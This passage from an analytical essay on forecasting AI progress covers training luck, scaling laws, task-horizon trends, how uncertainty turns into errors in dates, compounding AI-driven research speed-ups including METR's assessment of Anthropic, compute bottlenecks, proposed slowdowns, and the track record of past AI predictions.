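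Most of these are limits on speed, and they may eventually give way. But when forecasting the level a technology will reach by a given date, a slow process can have the same effect as a ceiling. If hospitals take thirty years to adopt a technology, what it could do in a laboratory is a poor guide to medicine in fifteen years. Physics also limits what AI can achieve. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of energy, where the physics is so well understood that even a superintelligence would probably build something people had at least considered.

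AI's abilities therefore plausibly have a higher ceiling than those of ordinary technology, but it is much less certain that AI's effects by a given date do. Even for ability, the evidence shows only that the ceiling is above the best people in some tasks. Nobody has calculated a limit for intelligence as Shockley and Queisser did for the efficiency of single-junction solar cells, so forecasters of AI's abilities in 2050 have to allow for limits just above today's best people in some tasks and far above them in others, without knowing which tasks are which.

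## What high variance in AI capability does to a forecast

If nobody knows how capable AI can become or how fast it will improve, its possible levels of ability in 2050 must span a wide range. People often call this "high variance", but they also use that phrase for two other things, which affect forecasts differently.

*Capability spread* is this scatter across possible futures. *Unevenness* is the variation in one system's ability from task to task, as when a model proves theorems but is bad at choosing research projects. Training runs also vary, so two models trained in the same way can end up with different abilities by chance.

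### Luck in training

A language model starts with random numbers in its network and reads its training text in a random order. The *seed* fixes these random choices, so researchers can measure the effect of luck by changing only the seed.

Luck hardly affects the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which training directly reduces. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five small models differed only in their random seeds, and their losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Test scores vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds for a model with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The average score stayed within half a point, but scores on one grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds in models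 about half that size, even when the training text came in the same order. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a small model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one coding score's was 6.9.

Luck matters most when a model is barely capable of learning a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of tiny models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did fairly well and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden leap in performance because one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

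Researchers found something similar in real language models. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. Only some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers, while nearly all copies of a model three times as large did.

Luck in which abilities a new model acquires makes the next model's abilities hard to predict, but it matters much less for a forecast about 2050. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and each has a 30% chance of acquiring some ability. The ability arrives after 3.3 models on average, and luck typically moves the date by about eleven months. In practice the chance would probably rise as models grew, so luck would matter even less.

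### Predicting abilities from scale

Loss is also fairly predictable as models grow. A *scaling law* describes how it falls:

loss = *E* + *A*/*p*^*a* + *B*/*d*^*b*

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the other quantities from smaller models. Each doubling of size or data lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the loss never falls below *E*.

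But people want to know what a model will be able to do, and its loss isn't enough to predict that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On others, performance got worse as loss fell, moved up and down, or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one team's models but improved steadily in another's.

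A later study with the same lead researcher is more optimistic about predicting loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws hold for models as small as four million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings carefully enough. The team could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

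Better methods can also predict test scores more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of other models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But these predictions cover existing tests and fairly familiar kinds of model, while a thirty-year forecast also has to allow for training methods and tests that don't exist yet.

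### A milestone that waits for the hardest task

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI ability by *task horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a set success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. They did much worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

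The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real work that its staff do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two that rank highest on the group's own index of general ability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Unevenness like this makes some milestones very hard to date. In surveys of AI researchers, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI therefore arrives only when AI masters the last task. Suppose AI outperforms people at 95 of 100 tasks by 2030 but needs until 2055 for the other five. A forecaster who predicted HLMI for 2030 would be off by 25 years, despite being right about 95 of the tasks.

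The chance of HLMI also depends on whether abilities improve together. Suppose twenty tasks are especially hard, and each has a 90% chance of being within AI's reach by 2040. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI can do all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a single breakthrough would solve them all, the chance is 90%.

AI's abilities seem to improve together to a large extent. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single general factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation that different tests share. Some of this may reflect only that newer models are better at most things. After adjusting for release date, the share was 59.6%, though the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tests also tend to cover work that is easy to mark, so these figures may be weak evidence about the tasks that will delay HLMI.

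Researchers' forecasts suggest that the hardest tasks are easy to forget. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a large survey whose median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap is odd because HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines could presumably do every job. RAND explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the survey asked respondents to consider only feasibility. Perhaps people imagine typical tasks when asked about tasks, but the most difficult jobs when asked about jobs.

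### Errors in level and errors in date

The wide range of capability levels AI might reach would make forecasting harder even if AI were equally good at every task. How much harder depends on whether someone is forecasting how capable AI will be by a given date or when it will reach a given level.

Suppose the cost of a technology halves every year, and it turns out to be twice as high as a forecaster expected. The level forecast is wrong by a factor of two, but the technology will reach the expected cost only one year late. If the cost takes ten years to halve, the same factor of two means a delay of ten years. As a rough rule:

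date error = error in the logarithm of the level / drift

Farmer and Lafond's formula for trend forecasts shows how much volatility matters. With ten years of past changes and a ten-year horizon, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is √20, or about 4.47, times the volatility. For transistors that is 4.47 × 0.24 = 1.07, so the cost forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.9. Dividing 1.07 by the drift of 0.50 per year gives a typical error of 2.1 years in the date when transistors reach a given cost.

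| | Drift | Volatility | Level error | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.9-fold | 2.1 years |
| US milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.09-fold | 4.5 years |

Milk production ten years from now is much easier to forecast than transistor costs, but the date when it will reach a given level is harder to forecast. Milk production improves slowly, so even a small shortfall takes years to make up. Transistor costs fall so fast that a large shortfall causes only a short delay.

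The rule is only approximate, especially for slow technologies. If a forecaster expects milk to reach some level in ten years, it will take twenty years if the true drift is half the estimate and five if the drift is double. Late arrivals therefore tend to miss the forecast by more years than early ones.

The error in a date forecast depends on how large the volatility is compared with the drift. The five fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection all have less volatility than drift, and their typical date errors at ten years are between 2.1 and 4.4 years. The volatility is larger than the drift in about half of all 53 technologies, including solar panels, which have a date error of 6.7 years.

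A fast trend doesn't help much if the forecaster is unsure how fast it is. Suppose a technology's drift could be either 1 or 3. After ten years, the two possible levels differ by a factor of about 500 million. The faster trend takes 3.3 years to reach the level that the slower one reaches in ten, so the waiting times differ far less than the levels do, but still by a factor of three. That factor would also be three if the possible drifts were 0.01 and 0.03.

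Forecasts of when a technology will reach a given level can also be worse than forecasts of the level itself, most obviously when progress stops just short of the target. A forecaster in 1958 who expected today's ordinary airliners to cruise at 1,000 km/h would have been only about 10% too high. But if they had expected airliners to reach that speed by 1965, they would already be off by more than sixty years.

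### Why forecasts of computing did best

This helps explain why old forecasts did so well on information technology. Scorers mostly checked whether something had happened by or near a certain date, and a fast trend makes both easier to predict. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a ten-year forecast of when transistors will reach a given cost should pass Fye and colleagues' 30% rule (three years either way) about 84% of the time. A similar forecast for milk should pass only about half the time.

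Even a large error in forecasting the cost of computing would have mattered little. If computing in 2000 had been ten times more expensive than expected in 1967, much of what Kahn and Wiener predicted for computing could still have come true a few years later.

Speed is only part of the explanation. The solvent isopropyl alcohol became only about 4% cheaper each year, but its volatility was only 0.02, so its date error is nearly as small as the transistor's. Many of the failed forecasts, such as the one for human hibernation, also had no trend to extend.

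### The trend model applied to AI

AI's costs have fallen much faster than the transistor's. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) finds that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

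A 13-fold yearly fall is a drift of 2.56, about five times the transistor's. The record is too short to give a reliable volatility, but Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster technologies are more volatile offers a rough guess. Their fit on logarithmic scales is:

volatility = 0.51 × drift^0.72

For a drift of 2.56, this gives a volatility of almost exactly 1, while their straight line gives about 2. Both are guesses well outside the data, since the fastest technology in the collection, DNA sequencing, had a drift of only 0.84. What follows therefore illustrates how such a fast trend behaves and is not a forecast.

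With five years of past data, a five-year horizon and a volatility of 1, the typical error in the natural logarithm of cost is √10, or 3.16. This makes a cost forecast wrong by a factor of about 24, but a forecast of when the cost will reach a given level wrong by only 1.2 years. With a volatility of 2, the errors are about 500-fold and 2.4 years. The forecast could therefore be useful for estimating when a given AI ability will cost a tenth of a cent, even though it would be of very little use in budgeting for that ability in 2031.

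Even the drift depends heavily on what researchers measure. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report behind the 13-fold figure, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases it on test results since 2023. Only coarser evidence goes back to 2021.

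Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the posted prices of AI services and found a much smaller drift than Epoch AI did. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 a year on the logarithmic scale, or roughly by half. The price of each completed task stopped falling because newer models generate more text as they reason. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the drift by 0.49 but barely affected the ranking of the models. Zhu and Epoch AI may both be right, since the price of what companies sell can fall more slowly than the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

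None of these figures measures how capable the best AI is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer by combining many tests into one scale. It extrapolates a gain of 1.8 units over three years, about twice the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5. But nobody knows what a model 1.8 units better could do, so even a precise forecast may not be very informative.

The trend also has to slow down or stop long before thirty years have passed. At 13-fold a year, costs would fall by a factor of about 10³³ over that time. An answer that costs 0.04 cents today would then cost a few billionths as much as the electricity an ordinary computer needs, at minimum, to erase one bit at room temperature.

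A thirty-year forecast therefore depends mostly on when the trend breaks. If it could break at any point between five and fifteen years from now, the possible costs differ by a factor of up to 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion. The same uncertainty would give a factor of about 150 for transistors and 1.2 for milk. If AI reaches the required level before the break, it probably does so within a few years of the forecast date. Otherwise, it may take decades longer or never get there.

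### Where to put the threshold

Forecasters also have to decide what level of ability counts. Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project try to predict the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They originally did this by estimating the task horizon such an AI would need.

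According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon, measured on tasks an AI completes 80% of the time, from three working years to one, partly because a new model had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

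If the current horizon is three hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, a horizon of three working years is 11 doublings away, which takes 5.0 years at 5.5 months per doubling. A horizon of one working year is 9.4 doublings away, which takes 3.1 years at 4 months per doubling. Lowering only the threshold would have shortened Kokotajlo's forecast by about nine months, while changing only the doubling time would have shortened it by about sixteen.

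When progress is as fast as AI's, even a large disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date only modestly. A threefold disagreement shifts the date by six to nine months for AI's task horizon, but by eleven years for the price of solar panels and 55 years for milk production.

That holds only if the right threshold is somewhere on the scale. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they didn't know which task horizon marks an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. An AI might complete very long tasks with checkable answers and still lack the judgment to replace a team of engineers.

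They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's version, engineers currently work twice as fast with AI, and the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32 times as fast would add only about four months. The three forecasters found that task horizons, this speed-up and AI companies' revenue all give similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three.

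The scale used to measure AI progress can change too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an old and a new version of its tests. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 5.5 months would become about 4.6 months even if AI progressed as before. The 1.2 figure is imprecise, with a 95% range from 1.02 to 1.39, but the AI Futures Project gave the switch to the new version as one reason for its faster estimate. Costa also found that 73% of the quantitative results in a collection of evidence on AI progress came from METR, so a flaw in METR's tests could affect many forecasts.

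### "Unpredictable, therefore far off"

Greater uncertainty about when an AI milestone will arrive makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. A milestone that nobody can date may therefore be near, even though people often use "speculative" to mean "distant".

Suppose a fairly confident forecaster's median for some milestone is twenty years away, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in the waiting time. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the milestone has about a 0.03% chance of arriving within five years. If the typical error is a factor of three, that chance is about 10%. The chance that the milestone takes more than eighty years rises by the same amount.

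Greater uncertainty raises the average waiting time from about 22 years to 37, because very late dates raise an average more than very early ones lower it. But the average would badly mislead someone who needs to prepare for the milestone if there were also a 10% chance of it arriving in less than five years.

Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has this lopsided shape. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The 10% date is about two and a half years before the median, while the 90% date is about forty years after it. One would expect roughly this shape if a fast trend either reaches the threshold soon or breaks before reaching it. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

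A related mistake is to assume that AI will take a very long time to learn a task because it has made no measurable progress on it yet. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 list of AI's abilities didn't include programming, mathematics or image generation, which had all become important by 2025.

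Erdil starts instead from the human brain. By his estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, and AI developers already use more than that to train a model. But they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, while developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 to 19 remaining powers of ten. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of them. That gives them up to about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model.

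So even someone who claims to know almost nothing about how hard the problem is may have to accept a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. But this result depends on spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten. Spreading it evenly over the number of operations instead would give about one in a trillion. Powers of ten are more sensible when nobody knows even the rough size of a number, but ignorance doesn't produce a probability without a choice like this.

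The opposite fallacy is to conclude that something will happen soon because its timing is unpredictable. A 10% chance of an early date is a good reason to prepare for one, but a later date is still 90% likely. A forecaster needs evidence about AI itself to conclude that an early date is likely.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of it arriving by about the start of 2029. The group moved its forecast earlier because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. That estimate is a reason to expect an earlier date, but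 METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

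## How AI that speeds up AI research magnifies small differences

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace changed forecasts so much because speedups in AI research can compound. Better AI does more of the work of improving AI, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the improved AI does even more.

There is also an opposing effect. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. A simple equation combines the two effects:

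dS/dt = c·S^(1+b)

Here *S* is AI's level of ability, *c* sets the starting pace and *b* is the balance between the two effects. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of c·S^b. If *b* is zero, better AI exactly offsets the harder problems, and growth is exponential. As AI improves, growth slows if *b* is negative and speeds up if *b* is positive.

Suppose *S* is 1 today and *c* is 1 per year. After *t* years, *S* is (1 − bt)^(−1/b), or e^t if *b* is zero:

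| *b* | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.4 | 32 | 243 |
| −0.1 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.2 | 315 | about 1 million |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | no finite value |

All five cases start with the same growth rate. The highest level is only 1.7 times the lowest after two years, but 32 times the lowest after five. When *b* is 0.1, *S* grows to infinity by the end of the tenth year. Nothing real can do that, so growth must eventually hit a limit that the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or a ceiling on ability.

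Early data would hardly help tell these cases apart. If yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 1, roughly what Farmer and Lafond's pattern implies for AI's costs, they would typically change *S* by a factor of about four over two years.

Dates become uncertain too. *S* reaches 1,000 after 5 years if *b* is 0.1, after 7 if *b* is zero and after 15 if *b* is −0.2. It reaches a million after 7.5, 14 and 74 years respectively. A fast trend normally keeps date errors small, but here *b* determines whether the trend stays fast. An error in *c* matters less, because doubling *c* halves every waiting time.

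### Random timing

The equation gives one exact date for each value of *b*, but real growth also depends on luck. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to a similar equation for the output of the world economy since about 10,000 BC. A larger economy can support more invention, which makes it grow faster still, so good or bad luck in one century changes how soon every later stage arrives.

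The model therefore produces a distribution of dates. In half of the simulated futures, output had become infinite by 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result to mean that growth is unstable over long periods and that something missing from the model, such as natural resources, must eventually matter. The world economy has also grown more slowly in recent decades than the model suggests. The model doesn't represent AI, so 2047 is not a forecast about AI, but the model shows that the date of such a take-off can be very uncertain even when the equation is known.

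### What is known about *b*

Economists often write the growth rate of a technology as k·E^λ/S^β, where *E* is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the effort it supplies is proportional to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). So *b* is λ − β, which is positive when λ/β is greater than 1.

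Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimated that λ/β is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If λ is 0.6, *b* is 0.1 at the median and ranges from −0.9 to 0.43. That range for *b* is more than four times as wide as the one in the table. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

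The range is wide partly because the historical data come from a time when people did the research. The number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. *S* also has no agreed unit. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not that it can do twice as much research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months, but that significant disagreement remains.

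Researchers can also look for the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict four measures of AI's abilities. One curve is a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, as *S* does when *b* is positive. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can cause a one-time speed-up without any feedback.

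### METR's estimate

More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

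The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. METR included models that Anthropic never released, dating each one by when most employees could use it. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

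That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

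A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting speedup more plausible.

METR's overall figure is a judgment that draws on more than the index. Its range of 1.3 to 3 covers values that would not have surprised the team and is not a statistical interval. The team wasn't unanimous.

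METR's estimate that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is even more subjective. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about 2^0.8.

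Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would most need these to estimate *b*. METR could tell readers that the evidence existed and that its conclusions depended on it, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

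Outsiders already have reason to want such details. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

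We could not work out *b* even from a perfectly measured doubling. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stayed there, *c* has doubled and AI will reach each future level in half the time. If the pace doubled because *b* is positive, it will keep rising. Across METR's range for the current pace, the ten-year results in the table would arrive 3.3 to 7.7 years from now, but they would still range from 243 to infinity.

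### Computing power as a bottleneck

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's researchers estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work can speed up model development by much less, for example when an experiment that takes an hour to write has to wait a week for computers.

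Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through how much might disappear. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI's abilities grow through better algorithms and through larger training runs. If training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
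2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that researchers are now about ten times as fast.

This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is only weak evidence, because the estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions and the polls were emoji votes.

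The most controlled measurement is much narrower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared the two models on only one task and didn't measure how fast people would have been without AI.

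Future progress depends partly on how far faster researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, making researchers 12 times as fast makes software progress 3.9 times as fast, and making them 1,000 times as fast makes it 45 times as fast.

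Suppose instead that a fifth of the time needed for each improvement is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. Making the researchers 12 times as fast then makes progress 1/(0.2 + 0.8/12), or 3.75, times as fast, almost the same as before. But making them 1,000 times as fast makes progress only about 5 times as fast, and no greater speed-up could push it past 5. Evidence from 2026 could fit both formulas equally well, even though progress can keep accelerating under one and has nearly reached its maximum speed under the other.

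Tadepalli also disputes AI's share of the acceleration, putting it below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and accounting for that extra computing power lowers AI's share. METR's finding about training doesn't settle this, because a company can spend more on experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

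The 80% and the figure below 50% may partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit the result to AI or to the computers. The distinction matters for a forecast because copying software takes almost no time, while a company that needs more chips has to wait for factories and power stations.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. So AI can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs, which makes strong feedback more plausible. It also means that progress in algorithms doesn't have to speed up as much as Cotra assumes to double the overall pace. If algorithms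 account for 90% of normal progress, they need to improve only about 2.1 times as fast. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that experiments are the bottleneck.

METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the finding covers only the next year. A forecast for 2050 also depends on bottlenecks that nobody has reached yet.

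### Learning from use

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the slow real-world testing of technologies such as self-driving cars. Faster programming does little to shorten this testing, which is another reason to doubt runaway progress.

AI research is well suited to feedback because so much of it happens on computers and produces measurable results. METR's evidence also mostly concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend beyond them. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about self-driving cars but wrong about programming, in which case one value of *b* may not describe both.

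The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson argued that progress mostly comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, so a single project is unlikely to improve itself far beyond everyone else. General-purpose technologies have also tended to spread slowly, as electricity did. This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change as fast as AI research, but a weaker one against feedback inside an AI company, which can use a new model long before most of its customers do. But the company still needs revenue or investors to pay for more chips, so slow adoption could eventually hold back its research.

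### A deliberate slowdown

People could also decide to slow AI down. The equation has no term for this, and Lifland and colleagues leave it out of their forecasts too.

Proposals for a slowdown were common by late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later proposed that companies adopt common limits based on measures such as loss. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Forecasting AI's abilities would then also require predicting how long safety research will take to reach those milestones, which is hard too.

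The limits would also have to apply to the right measure. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks. Loss is measured after a model has learned from text, so it doesn't reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable.

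If nothing else changes, a two-year pause delays a milestone by about two years, whatever *b* is. But its effect on the level of AI at a fixed date depends heavily on *b*. If the pause starts after five years in the example, *S* after seven years is 32 instead of 80 when *b* is −0.2, and 1,024 instead of about 170,000 when *b* is 0.1.

Forecasters can account for a slowdown only by estimating how likely people are to choose one. If a technical model gives an 80% chance of some milestone by 2029, assuming no slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it is 25%, the overall chance is 60% (0.8 × 0.75). The 25% has to come from a judgment about politics and competition between companies, not from data on AI's abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and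 how companies divide their computing power. That would help outsiders notice a slowdown once it had begun, but they would still have to guess whether one was coming.

The forecasts can also affect that decision. Lifland and colleagues published their dates for a superhuman AI researcher together with an urgent call to pause or slow development. If companies heeded the call, the milestone would arrive later than forecast, and someone checking the dates in 2030 would find it hard to tell whether the delay was due to the warning or an error in the model.

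## How forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can check Lifland and colleagues' dates yet. But people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. The theorem was also about thirty years late if the Robbins conjecture counts, an algebra problem that a program solved in 1996, and nearly sixty years late if only a famous problem counts. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

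Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed.

The early predictions were too optimistic, but the record as a whole looks more optimistic than it was because of when it was checked. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so only predictions that it would arrive by then could be shown to be wrong. A prediction of 2100 might have been further off, but nobody could have shown that yet.

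In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, and radiologists still have jobs ten years after his prediction. Part of the mistake was to infer the future of an occupation from one of its tasks, reading scans. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so a program that reads scans well doesn't replace them.

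### What AI researchers expect

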